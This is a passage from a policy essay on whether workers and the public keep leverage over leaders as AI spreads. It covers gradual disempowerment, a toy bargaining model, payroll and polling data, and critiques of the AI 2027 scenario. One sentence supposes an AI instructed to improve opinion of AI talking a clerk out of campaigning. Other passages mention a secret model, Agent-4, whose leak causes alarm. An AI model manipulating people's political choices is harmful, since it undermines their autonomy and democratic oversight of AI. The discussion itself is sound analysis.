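Their best case is Norway, which was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. This suggests that voters can keep control of a rich state if they have strong institutions before the money arrives. But Norway is a mild test, because oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue and the government still needs its taxpayers.

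*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plans to seize power. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also without trying, because institutions need human workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay about 60%, and the two figures overlap because people spend what they earn. If AI does more of the work, less of the money passes through households, and companies have less reason to make what households want.

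Competition pushes companies and governments to keep replacing people with AI. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fall behind its rival. Taxing AI and paying everyone an income is the obvious remedy, but it could make things worse in one respect, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They might be richer than ever but have no means of objecting if the payments stopped.

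*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That combination may not last, because a slump like the one in Citrini's memo could cut investment in AI, as could a government elected to slow it down.

### A governor, a strike and a data centre

A toy example shows how these arguments fit together. All its figures are invented. A state governor is considering a law that would make insurers pay a year's wages to every clerk they replace with AI. The governor puts the cost of the law at $320 million, and will support it if

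probability of disruption × cost of disruption > cost of the concession

The clerks threaten to strike. The governor thinks there is a 50% chance of a strike, and that the resulting unpaid claims would cost the state's economy $1 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $500 million, so the governor gives in.

Two years later, AI handles most claims, and the same strike would do only $200 million of damage. The expected cost falls to $100 million, and the governor refuses. The clerks are just as angry and as likely to strike, but they have lost most of their leverage.

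Workers and households may have other kinds of leverage. The clerks and their families can vote against the governor. Customers can spend less or take their business out of state. A town can delay a data centre by refusing permission. The table gives each of these a probability and a cost, though the price it puts on losing an election is rather artificial.

| Source of leverage | Probability | Cost if it happens | Expected cost | Running total |
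|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, after automation | 50% | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Votes | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| Consumer demand | 20% | $250 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Local permits | 25% | $400 million | $100 million | $350 million |

The total passes $320 million only with the town's permit, and the governor then gives in again. If any one of the four were missing, the governor would refuse. A story that included the strike but left out the planning meeting would make the governor's change of mind look like generosity.

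Adding up the four losses makes sense only if the governor cares about all of them. But a strike hurts the insurers, an election hurts the governor, and a refused permit hurts the AI company. If the AI company decided alone, it might ignore everything except the permit and some lost customers. People can therefore have a lot of leverage without having any over the person who decides.

Small changes to the example bring in the other arguments.

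- Distrust: Before automation, suppose the clerks doubt that the payments will last, so the law would reduce the chance of a strike only from 50% to 20%. The governor would avoid 0.3 × $1 billion = $300 million in expected losses, which is less than the law costs. The clerks get nothing because they don't believe the offer.
- Secrecy: If the governor and the insurers settle everything before anyone hears of it, every probability in the table is close to zero. The costs no longer matter, however large they are. This is the insider view in its purest form.
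- Bottlenecks: Suppose AI handles most claims but the law requires a human signature on every payment. A strike by the few remaining clerks could still cost $1 billion. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads and collapse before it is complete. Workers' leverage might follow the same path, which would give them a short period in which to bargain.
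- Growth: If AI makes the state so rich that the law costs it the equivalent of only $90 million, the weakened strike is enough on its own. Leaders can become more generous while workers become weaker. That would explain why politicians in *AI 2027* hand out money freely and keep control to themselves.

### What leaders may not know about workers

The governor's decision depends on a guess that clerks have a 50% chance of striking. If advisers who had never met a clerk put the chance at 10%, the governor would refuse even before automation, and would then probably be surprised by a strike that cost $1 billion. Leaders and the people who write scenarios about them can both get the calculation wrong because they don't know how workers live.

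Historians have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson set out to rescue weavers, artisans and Luddites from "the enormous condescension of posterity". The Luddites broke textile machines in the 1810s, and in response Parliament made this punishable by death. Thompson showed that they often chose their targets, breaking the frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods and sparing others. A historian who relied on the authorities' letters might miss this and conclude that the Luddites simply hated machinery. Studying events from the point of view of ordinary people became known as history from below.

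The Luddites lost, but knowing their aims changes our view of what could have prevented the violence. They might have settled for rules on pay and quality. If they had hated the machines themselves, the government could only have banned the machines or sent in soldiers. The 10,000 protesters in *AI 2027* have no stated demands, so readers can't tell whether a modest concession would have satisfied them.

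James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) explains why officials miss such things. To govern a large population, a state simplifies it into maps, registers and averages, then plans for the simplified version. In Scott's first example, German scientific forestry, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation grew well, but later ones did badly because the planners had cleared away much of what kept the soil healthy.

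Scott also argues that organisations depend on practical knowledge that nobody has written down. He describes how taxi drivers in Paris protested by obeying every traffic regulation, which brought the centre of the city to a standstill. The drivers had leverage because traffic couldn't flow under the official rules without their judgement. An employer might hope to remove such leverage by capturing workers' knowledge. The recordings that OpenBrain buys to train Agent-2 could make the next protest like this less effective, though Scott would probably expect them to lack something important.

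Standpoint theory, as the political theorist Nancy Hartsock set it out in "The Feminist Standpoint" (1983), adapts an idea from Marx that people who do a society's work can come to understand things its rulers have reason not to notice. Hartsock thought they had to work out this understanding through analysis and political struggle. The philosopher Sandra Harding, in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), argued that researchers should start from the lives of people with less power, because this exposes assumptions that everyone in charge shares.

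Suppose an insurer's executives see that 90% of claims now go through the AI and conclude that it works. The clerks know that they redo a third of its decisions by hand. The executives' figure is correct, but they would overestimate how many clerks they could do without. A researcher who talked to the clerks first would quickly find the mistake.

No clerk can see a secret model such as Agent-4, however well she knows the system on her screen, and workers can also be wrong about what they do see. A clerk might blame AI for a colleague's dismissal when the real cause was a lost contract, and another in the same office might think the AI was excellent. Harding's advice is about where research should begin, so it doesn't require anyone to accept a worker's explanation. Executives' accounts need the same caution, though they are often treated as reliable because the executives were in the room.

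### If employers are slow to adopt AI

The insider view depends on events moving quickly. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, even if the technology improves fast. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to adopt it. Adoption is slow because habits, contracts and laws take time to change. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until decades later, when owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around them.

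If this is right, workplaces become much more important. The clerk's future would depend on thousands of insurers deciding separately how much to trust the agent, who checks its work and who pays for its mistakes. Clerks, unions, courts and regulators would have years to influence those decisions. A story set in one boardroom would miss most of them.

Rapid progress in 2026 has made part of this argument harder to defend. AI now does work in software and mathematics that many people expected to be years away. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly reply that a model's ability is different from its use in an insurance office. A model that can prove a theorem still can't sign a payment if the law requires a human signature. But their reply depends on adoption staying slow even when AI can help with the redesign. An AI that can write the new software, train the staff and draft the contracts removes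 some of the obstacles that slowed the adoption of electric motors, though it can't make a regulator or a nervous customer agree.

One kind of employer, the AI laboratory, can adopt AI very quickly. A laboratory that uses its own models for research needs no outside customer and few permits, and its staff already know how the models work. *AI 2027* relies on this exception. Alexander explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that, in the scenario, superintelligence arrives in data centres while the rest of the economy is almost unchanged, because factories and regulations haven't had time to slow it down. He says he is sceptical of the next stage, in which superintelligent AI converts industry in about a year.

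Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the insurance office while Kokotajlo and his co-authors are right about the laboratory. Workers' influence on leaders then depends on whether a laboratory can reach a decisive advantage without much outside help. It would still need electricity, chips, money and places to build, and the people who provide each of these could refuse. The town in the toy example has some leverage if the laboratory needs ten more data centres, but if its existing ones are enough, the clerks' years of bargaining could come too late.

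### A public that never organises

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, asks anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which it works. The writer should keep asking, "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether all the actors have already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing and the limits they face. A story fails this test if it needs countries to keep a treaty that each would gain by breaking.

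The test allows for people acting irrationally. When a reader objected that President Trump often acts on impulse, a reply on the AI Futures Project blog called equilibrium a "sanity check". A plan may depend on somebody acting against their interests, as long as its author gives a reason to expect it. The organisation's own *Plan A* openly makes such an exception for America. *Introducing Plan A* says that America "makes only good choices" while other countries behave naturally. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan deliberately assumes the government follows its recommendations.

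In *AI 2027*, people never build an organisation that makes demands, however much they fear for their jobs. That may be realistic. AI Futures Project lists coordination failures and ignorance among the reasons why actors don't pursue their interests, and both could apply to the public. A clerk, for example, gains little by giving up her evenings to a campaign that will succeed or fail whether or not she joins. She also doesn't know about Agent-4 until October 2027. Later, an AI instructed to improve public opinion of AI may talk her out of campaigning.

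In *AI 2027*, people don't organise over the job losses they can already see. Their ignorance of Agent-4 can't explain this, because a union of programmers wouldn't need to know about secret models to object when companies almost stopped hiring in July 2027. The difficulty of coordination is a better explanation, but people have overcome it before, and the scenario doesn't discuss why they fail this time.

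The candidates' behavior in the scenario's 2028 election is even harder to explain. Most voters want AI to stop, and unlike the clerk, a candidate gains personally from taking up a popular cause. Yet every candidate in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario promises some mixture of safety and winning the race with China. Perhaps voters fear China more than they fear AI, or perhaps no candidate thinks voters would believe a promise to stop. Either explanation would pass the equilibrium test if the scenario gave it.

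Another reader of the AI Futures Project blog commented that scenarios also "instantiate authority". Writers decide, often without noticing, who may make a decision and who can overrule it. A tabletop exercise can have the same weakness. It tends towards equilibrium because each player pursues the interests of an assigned role, but it leaves out the interests of a union or a town council if nobody is assigned to play one.

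In a variant scenario on the AI Futures Project blog, the public and the government have a greater "wakeup" than in *AI 2027*. This is partly because AI companies release models closer to their best, so people see what the technology can do and some lose their jobs to it. A "warning shot" incident also contributes. The variant's author still thinks it plausible that people "won't care until it's too late".

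## Labour-market and household evidence

In *AI 2027*, job losses are still small enough in October 2027 for economists to argue about them. In *Manna*, whole industries lose their workers. Data from 2026 can help readers judge both pictures if they distinguish measurement from attribution. Payroll records can show that an insurer employs fewer clerks in their early twenties than it did in 2022, but attributing that decline to AI requires an estimate of how many the insurer would have employed without AI.

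### Young workers in the payroll data

The best-known measurements come from ADP, which handles payroll for roughly one in six American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's monthly records for millions of people up to September 2025. They divided workers into six age groups and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

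Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Employment of young customer service workers fell similarly, while the number of young health aides grew. Among older workers in occupations exposed to AI, employment mostly held steady.

A company can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, so the economists also compared jobs within the same firm. In simplified form, their regression for each age group is:

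log(expected employment) = usual level for this firm and exposure group + this firm's situation this month + exposure gap

The second term absorbs anything that affects all of a firm's workers of that age in a given month, such as a lost contract. The third is the difference between the more exposed jobs and the least exposed. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed.

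The 16% is a relative fall, not the share of young workers in the most exposed jobs who lost them. If a firm's least exposed jobs for young people grew from 100 to 110 and its most exposed ones fell from 100 to 92, the relative fall would be about 16% (92 ÷ 110 = 0.84), although only eight jobs had gone.

Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks, such as accounting, and rose where it mostly assists people, such as nursing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear divergence in salaries. Employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners rather than paying them less.

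The pattern continued in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reported figures for 4.6 million workers up to April. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was shrinking by 3.8% a year in highly exposed occupations and growing by 2% in the least exposed ones. Employment in exposed occupations had also fallen among workers aged 31 to 34, but had risen among those aged 35 to 40. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations had shrunk by only 0.2% in a year. By June, the relative gap for the youngest workers had reached 19%.

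### Interest rates, overhiring and other suspects

The decline is large, but AI is not the only possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations was already falling between those dates. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work makes beginners harder to train.

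Brynjolfsson answered these objections in Lichtenberg's article. Higher interest rates should hurt construction most, but construction has very low exposure to AI. The pattern also held when the economists removed the technology sector and separated out jobs that people can do from home. These checks make it unlikely that any one of the rival causes explains the whole pattern.

These findings don't establish when AI began to affect beginners' employment. According to SIEPR, once Brynjolfsson and his co-authors added further controls, the decline among beginners wasn't notable until 2024. That date is more plausible, since few employers could have replaced anyone with the AI of 2022. AI may well have caused much of the decline since 2024 but little of the decline before it.

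Broader measures show hardly any effect. Unemployment among the most exposed fifth of workers rose by 0.77 percentage points after 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points among the least exposed. Only 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had changed their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. In another study that SIEPR reviewed, firms that bought AI grew by 10% over two years, though growing firms may have more money to spend on AI.

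Unemployment figures miss displaced people who find other work. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, avoided this problem by measuring each college major's exposure to AI, based on the occupations its graduates had entered before the technology spread. A computer science graduate therefore counts as exposed even if she works as a cashier.

*AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports economists' findings that, for the majors most exposed to AI, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by five percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13%. About half of the lost earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paid industries such as restaurants and retail. The effects weakened as graduates gained experience, but the economists don't yet have enough data to tell whether they will last.

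These outcomes diverged immediately after ChatGPT's release, which Orr and colleagues take as a sign of AI's influence. The timing is also a reason for caution, because employers usually need more than a few months to reorganise work. But the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Class of 2026* that exposure to AI did not appear to be driving the weak job market. It noted that fewer young graduates were in jobs that didn't need a degree than in 2017.

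### Jobs that nobody lost

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an attempt to estimate how many jobs employers never offered, by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Their November 2026 report extended the growth in American white-collar jobs between 2005 and 2019 and compared the result with actual employment:

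33.4 million expected − 31.9 million actual = 1.5 million missing jobs

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Another 800,000 white-collar jobs are missing because expected growth did not happen. The researchers wrote of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place," but cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

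The actual employment figure is a measurement, but the expected one depends on which years the researchers use to draw the trend. Burning Glass's own chief economist, Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, had earlier estimated a gap twice as large. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) gives figures that imply something in between. The core white-collar sectors gained 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have lost 19,000 a month since. If the earlier pace had continued for the next 37 months, there would be about 2.5 million more jobs:

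(49,000 + 19,000) × 37 ≈ 2.5 million

The definitions of white-collar work differ somewhat, but the choice of years matters too. A trend line from 2005 to 2019 includes the financial crisis and is likely to be flatter than one that starts in 2013.

Levanon argued against overhiring as the main cause, because employment in late 2022 had only just returned to its old trend. This argument depends on the trend line chosen. With a flatter line, the same employment would have been above trend, and some of the later fall would look like a correction. Levanon's stronger point is that about two million of the three million jobs he counts as missing are in professional and business services and only 246,000 are in information, so a correction for overhiring in the technology industry can't explain most of them.

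Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in these sectors is 1.9% below its November 2022 peak, while their output has continued to grow. AI could have made that possible, but so could better management or ordinary software, and output per worker was rising before AI could do much office work.

### Why a missing job is hard to write about

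A dismissal happens to a particular person at a particular time and place, so a novelist can write it as a scene. The 1.5 million missing jobs involve no such event, and nobody can identify the people who would have held them.

In the opening example, the clerk's son gets an email saying that a trainee scheme has closed. If the insurer would have taken five of 400 applicants, and nobody knows which five, each applicant has lost a 1.25% chance of a job. The strongest candidates will probably find work at another company, where each will take a place that somebody else would have got. The person who takes a shop job instead may never have heard of the insurer.

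Writers can still portray someone looking for work, as *Europe 2031* does with Caroline's brother and *The Big Drift* does with the graduate. But readers have to trust the writer about the cause, since neither character could prove that AI caused a particular rejection.

Journalists can report layoffs much more easily than hiring that never happens, and companies increasingly blame layoffs on AI. Some executives and economists doubt these explanations, as does SIEPR. Some companies seem to be cutting staff to pay for AI or to undo earlier overhiring. Human resources executives say that AI's effects are clearer where companies merge roles or avoid hiring. Reported layoffs may therefore be weaker evidence about AI than vacancies that never appear. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries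 with widespread AI use, but had hardly changed in the wider economy.

### Choosing a degree

Families can react before anyone loses a job. A family like the clerk's, choosing a degree in 2026, has to guess what employers will want in 2030. They might hear about the young software developers and choose nursing instead. If many families do the same, programmers who graduate in 2030 will face less competition, but this will help them only if the jobs still exist.

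Some students may already be changing their choice of major. Fortune (2026) described a Goldman Sachs analysis that traced graduates of more than 180 majors to their occupations and scored those occupations for automation risk. Students have usually taken a few years to respond to bad news, because they watch how earlier graduates fare and can't easily switch majors. Goldman's analyst suggested that publicity about AI may be speeding up their response.

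Another think tank, the Economic Innovation Group, however, reports in *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* that it found no sign that students are avoiding AI-exposed degrees in general. Both findings could be right if families worry about programming but not about accounting or journalism, which are also highly exposed. In that case, families would be responding to what they have heard about one profession rather than to exposure itself.

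### A model with three futures

Most of the stories are about the next few years, which payroll data cannot yet cover. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn assumptions about AI into figures for the American economy in 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September. It gives no probabilities for its three scenarios.

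The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. In it, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62% of workers. A user chooses how much work AI could affect, how much of that work people actually do with AI, and how much more productive AI makes that work. The user also sets how often AI replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new human tasks appear. The model also needs assumptions about how easily displaced workers can change occupation and how quickly growing occupations advertise jobs.

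| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI work that needs no worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
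| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The first step can be done on paper. The gain in overall productivity is roughly labour's share of income, multiplied by the work AI could affect, the share done with AI, and the gain per task. The economists express the gain per task as a logarithm, which is 0.8 in the extreme scenario:

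0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 14%

The full simulation gives 13.4%. GDP rises by more than this because companies also invest heavily in computers and other capital.

When AI takes over tasks, employers in the model first leave vacancies unfilled and lay people off only if that isn't enough. In normal times, about 0.63% of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month, or 7% a year. An employer could therefore make the substantial scenario's 3.9% cut in cognitive jobs over three and a half years without laying anyone off. Unemployment still rises, because people who leave have fewer cognitive jobs to move to and find it hard to enter another occupation.

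In the extreme scenario, the split of losses between pay and jobs depends on how quickly wages fall. If wages adjust immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed, but cognitive workers' wages are 42% lower than they would be without AI. If wages hardly adjust, pay is slightly higher than it would be without AI, but unemployment reaches 24%. Someone who looked only at the unemployment rate could miss the wage loss in the first case.

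Korinek and colleagues name *AI 2027* as one of the benchmarks for their extreme scenario, but their version is milder. In it, physical tasks hold back research, so AI speeds up scientific progress only slightly, and robots don't advance rapidly. The model also leaves out what happens when unemployed people stop spending, so it can't be used to test Citrini's loop of layoffs and falling demand. Its starting figure for the work AI affects is based on data from late 2025 and may already be too low.

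In August 2026 the economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median answers were that AI would reach that level on six of the eight tasks by 2030, that people would use it for 40% of what it could do, and that a displaced worker would need about eight months.

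The model used the responses of the 3,259 people who answered all five survey questions to calculate a median unemployment rate of 4.6% and GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. These figures are close to the substantial scenario, but respondents did not predict them themselves. Opinions in the survey varied widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suited it and 49% expecting it to cut the time at least in half. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts about one respondent in ten close to the extreme scenario.

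### One household in the extreme scenario

The average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher than it would be without AI. That average is a poor guide to a particular family's earnings, as the following example with invented salaries shows. Suppose the claims clerk's husband drives a delivery van, and each of them would earn $50,000 in 2030 if AI had no effect. The example leaves out taxes, benefits and price changes.

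| What happens to the clerk | Her pay | His pay | Household | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her job | $44,250 | $66,800 | $111,050 | +11% |
| Is unemployed all year | $0 | $66,800 | $66,800 | −33% |
| Changes occupation, as in the model | $66,800 | $66,800 | $133,600 | +34% |
| Changes occupation and takes a 20% pay cut | $40,000 | $66,800 | $106,800 | +7% |

If he worked in an office too, they would be 11.5% worse off even if both kept their jobs, and 56% worse off if one of them was out of work all year.

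The third row looks too good because, in the model, anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage of the new group. A claims clerk who becomes an electrician wouldn't earn an electrician's full wage in her first week. Korinek and colleagues note that displaced workers who find new jobs have typically taken pay cuts of 10% to 20%, and the fourth row applies the 20% cut.

The model doesn't distinguish people by age, and it spreads new workers across the two groups and the unemployed in proportion to the size of each. The economists' extreme scenario therefore can't show whether beginners suffer most, although that is the clearest result in the payroll data. Anthropic accepts reviewers' broader point that a model without individual workers gives only a coarse picture of the losses from displacement.

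The family's savings also matter. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, but income from capital is 81% higher. A couple with a large share portfolio could come out ahead even if both lost their jobs, but this couple has put off buying a boiler, which suggests they have little saved. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore cognitive workers' lost income. The country could afford it, but they know of no precedent for a transfer of that size in response to new technology.

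### What earlier job losses did to people

Household stories often show a lost job leading to illness, shame and trouble at home. Research on past layoffs supports much of this. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied Pennsylvania workers who had been with their employers for at least six years when those firms shrank in the early 1980s. The workers' earnings began to fall before they left, and several years later they were still earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise.

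Sullivan and Till von Wachter later linked such records to deaths in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009). Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, the annual risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. These increases would shorten the life of a man who lost his job at 40 by 1 to 1.5 years.

Children can be affected too. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Philip Oreopoulos, Marianne Page and Ann Huff Stevens, 2008) found that Canadian sons whose fathers had lost jobs when firms closed earned about 9% less as adults than similar men, and that the effect was strongest in poorer families. The narrator of *Busy*, who never worked in the mill but grew up with its effects, is plausible.

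*The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, is the best-known town-level study. American districts whose factories competed with Chinese imports had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people on disability and other benefits. The country as a whole gained cheaper goods, but the gains mostly didn't make up for these districts' losses.

These results may not carry over to AI. The Pennsylvania men had spent years learning skills that were worth most to one employer, and many lived where steel and other heavy industry were collapsing. A 23-year-old who never gets an office job hasn't built up such skills and is more like someone who graduates in a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in recessions earned less at first but had, on average, caught up after eight to ten years.

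That recovery happened because the economy improved and employers began hiring again. If AI keeps taking over beginners' tasks, today's graduates may not recover in the same way. But a country growing at 15% a year could support them far more generously than Pennsylvania supported its steelworkers. The local effects could also differ, because office jobs cluster in large cities with many other employers, where one closure is less likely to ruin the local economy.

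### How the stories compare with the data

*AI 2027* describes turmoil among junior software engineers in late 2026 and little harm to the job market as a whole, which largely matches the payroll data. The forecast deserves only moderate credit for this, because young developers' employment had already been falling for more than two years when it came out in April 2025. "Turmoil" is also hard to prove wrong. SIEPR notes that job postings for software developers grew faster than postings for other occupations in the year to July 2026, which is as consistent with a recovery as with turmoil. The payroll data cannot test the scenario's claim that people who manage teams of AIs earn a great deal, because the data record occupations and salaries, not who supervises an AI.

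The mass unemployment in *Manna* has not happened, and the order of events is different too. In the story, machines take over restaurants and shops early on, whereas in 2026 some graduates go to work there when they can't find office jobs. *Lay-offs* is closer to the data in being about an office worker, but Lara has a permanent contract, and the people affected in the data appear to be mainly those who never got one. Neither story was meant to describe 2026, so these differences aren't failed predictions, but the stories would still mislead a reader who expected displacement to begin with mass dismissals.

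Caroline's brother and the graduate in *The Big Drift* fit the evidence better, but both characters were written in 2026, when the findings about young workers were already well known.

Some of the boldest forecasts can't be tested yet. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, so the forecast period runs until 2030. *AI 2027* can be checked sooner, because companies in its scenario almost stop hiring new programmers in July 2027. If they hired nobody, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 would fall by roughly 25% a year, because about a quarter of them would turn 26 each year without being replaced. Employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs is currently falling by 3.8% a year.

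## Polls, protests and deals among leaders

Polls, protests and published agreements from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on two questions that payroll records can't answer: whether people accept that AI companies and governments have the right to decide how AI develops, and whether objecting has any effect.

### How the question changes the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that used random samples. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. All five surveys found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the question. The table shows three of the surveys, including those reported in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) and *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more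 data centers* (ABC News, 2026).

| Poll in 2026 | Adults | Choice offered | Negative | Positive | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | −21 |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% | −43 |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | −15 |

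Pew's net figure is the lowest mainly because 37% of people chose the middle answer, which left few who called themselves excited. Pew's trend over time is more informative than a comparison between polls. In 2021, about two people were mainly concerned for every one who was mainly excited, and the ratio is now more than five to one.

One October poll, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), found opinion almost evenly split, with 46% viewing AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Navigator usually recruits from panels that people join themselves, so Roser would probably have excluded this poll. The result is still believable, since more than half of those polled use AI every week. In the Ipsos poll, too, people were evenly split on whether AI was good for them personally, although most thought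 it bad for society.

Young people have the most negative opinions of AI. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, and that most Americans have little or no trust in how businesses use AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of AI experts are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with only 23% of the American public. *AI 2027* relied on feedback from AI specialists, and it could easily have underestimated public hostility if that feedback had covered only the specialists' own opinions.

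### Disliking AI and ranking it first

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup (2026) used the same wording in July. Interviewers record what people say instead of offering a list of answers, and the results add up to more than 100% because some people name several problems.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of people named in September 2026. Poor leadership and government came first with 30%, followed by the cost of living with 13%. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might have answered "unemployment", but only 1% of people gave that answer.

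In spring 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues defended a forecast that only 4% of people would name AI as the top problem in this poll in 2027. A YouTube reviewer had objected that an AI able to hack on its own would alarm more people than that. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the most frightening abilities would stay secret, and that even problems many people worry about barely move the poll. Climate change had just scored 1%. In the scenario, 20% name AI in October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4, so the 4% presumably describes the months before the leak.

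The forecast looks reasonable so far, but Gallup's figures can change sharply in a crisis. The share of people naming any economic problem rose from 16% in July 2007 to 77% in November 2008. While discussing a poll by the magazine The Argument, one of its staff worried that voters would come to care about AI because of a crisis. The poll found that voters oppose banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

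AI also ranks low in polls that offer a list of issues. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people online in January and placed AI 29th of 39 issues, although AI had risen more than any other issue in a year. In the same survey, 69% expected an AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) concluded that negative feeling does not readily lead to political action, since Americans have disliked social media for ten years without much result. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, noted that AI was missing from Gallup's list but still predicted that it would be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election.

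People's willingness to act on AI doesn't depend only on how much they dislike it or how high they rank it among their concerns. A retired couple might worry far more about the price of food than about AI, and still spend several evenings at the town hall because a developer wants to build a data centre behind their house. About two-thirds of Americans in the Ipsos poll opposed new data centres, and opposition was higher when the site was in their own community.

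### Marches of hundreds

Reports of protests in 2026 describe fairly small crowds.

- February, Virginia: 200 people marched on the state capital over data centres, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.
- Late February, London: a march went past the offices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. The organisers counted up to 500 people.
- 3 March, San Francisco: about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI over its contract with the Pentagon.
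- 11 July, San Francisco: hundreds marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, shows banners calling for a pause).
- 17 September, San Francisco: Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a software conference.
- 19 November, San Francisco: more than 100 people rallied at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on AI that designs and builds its own successors, as Malen (2026), in *Photos*, reported.

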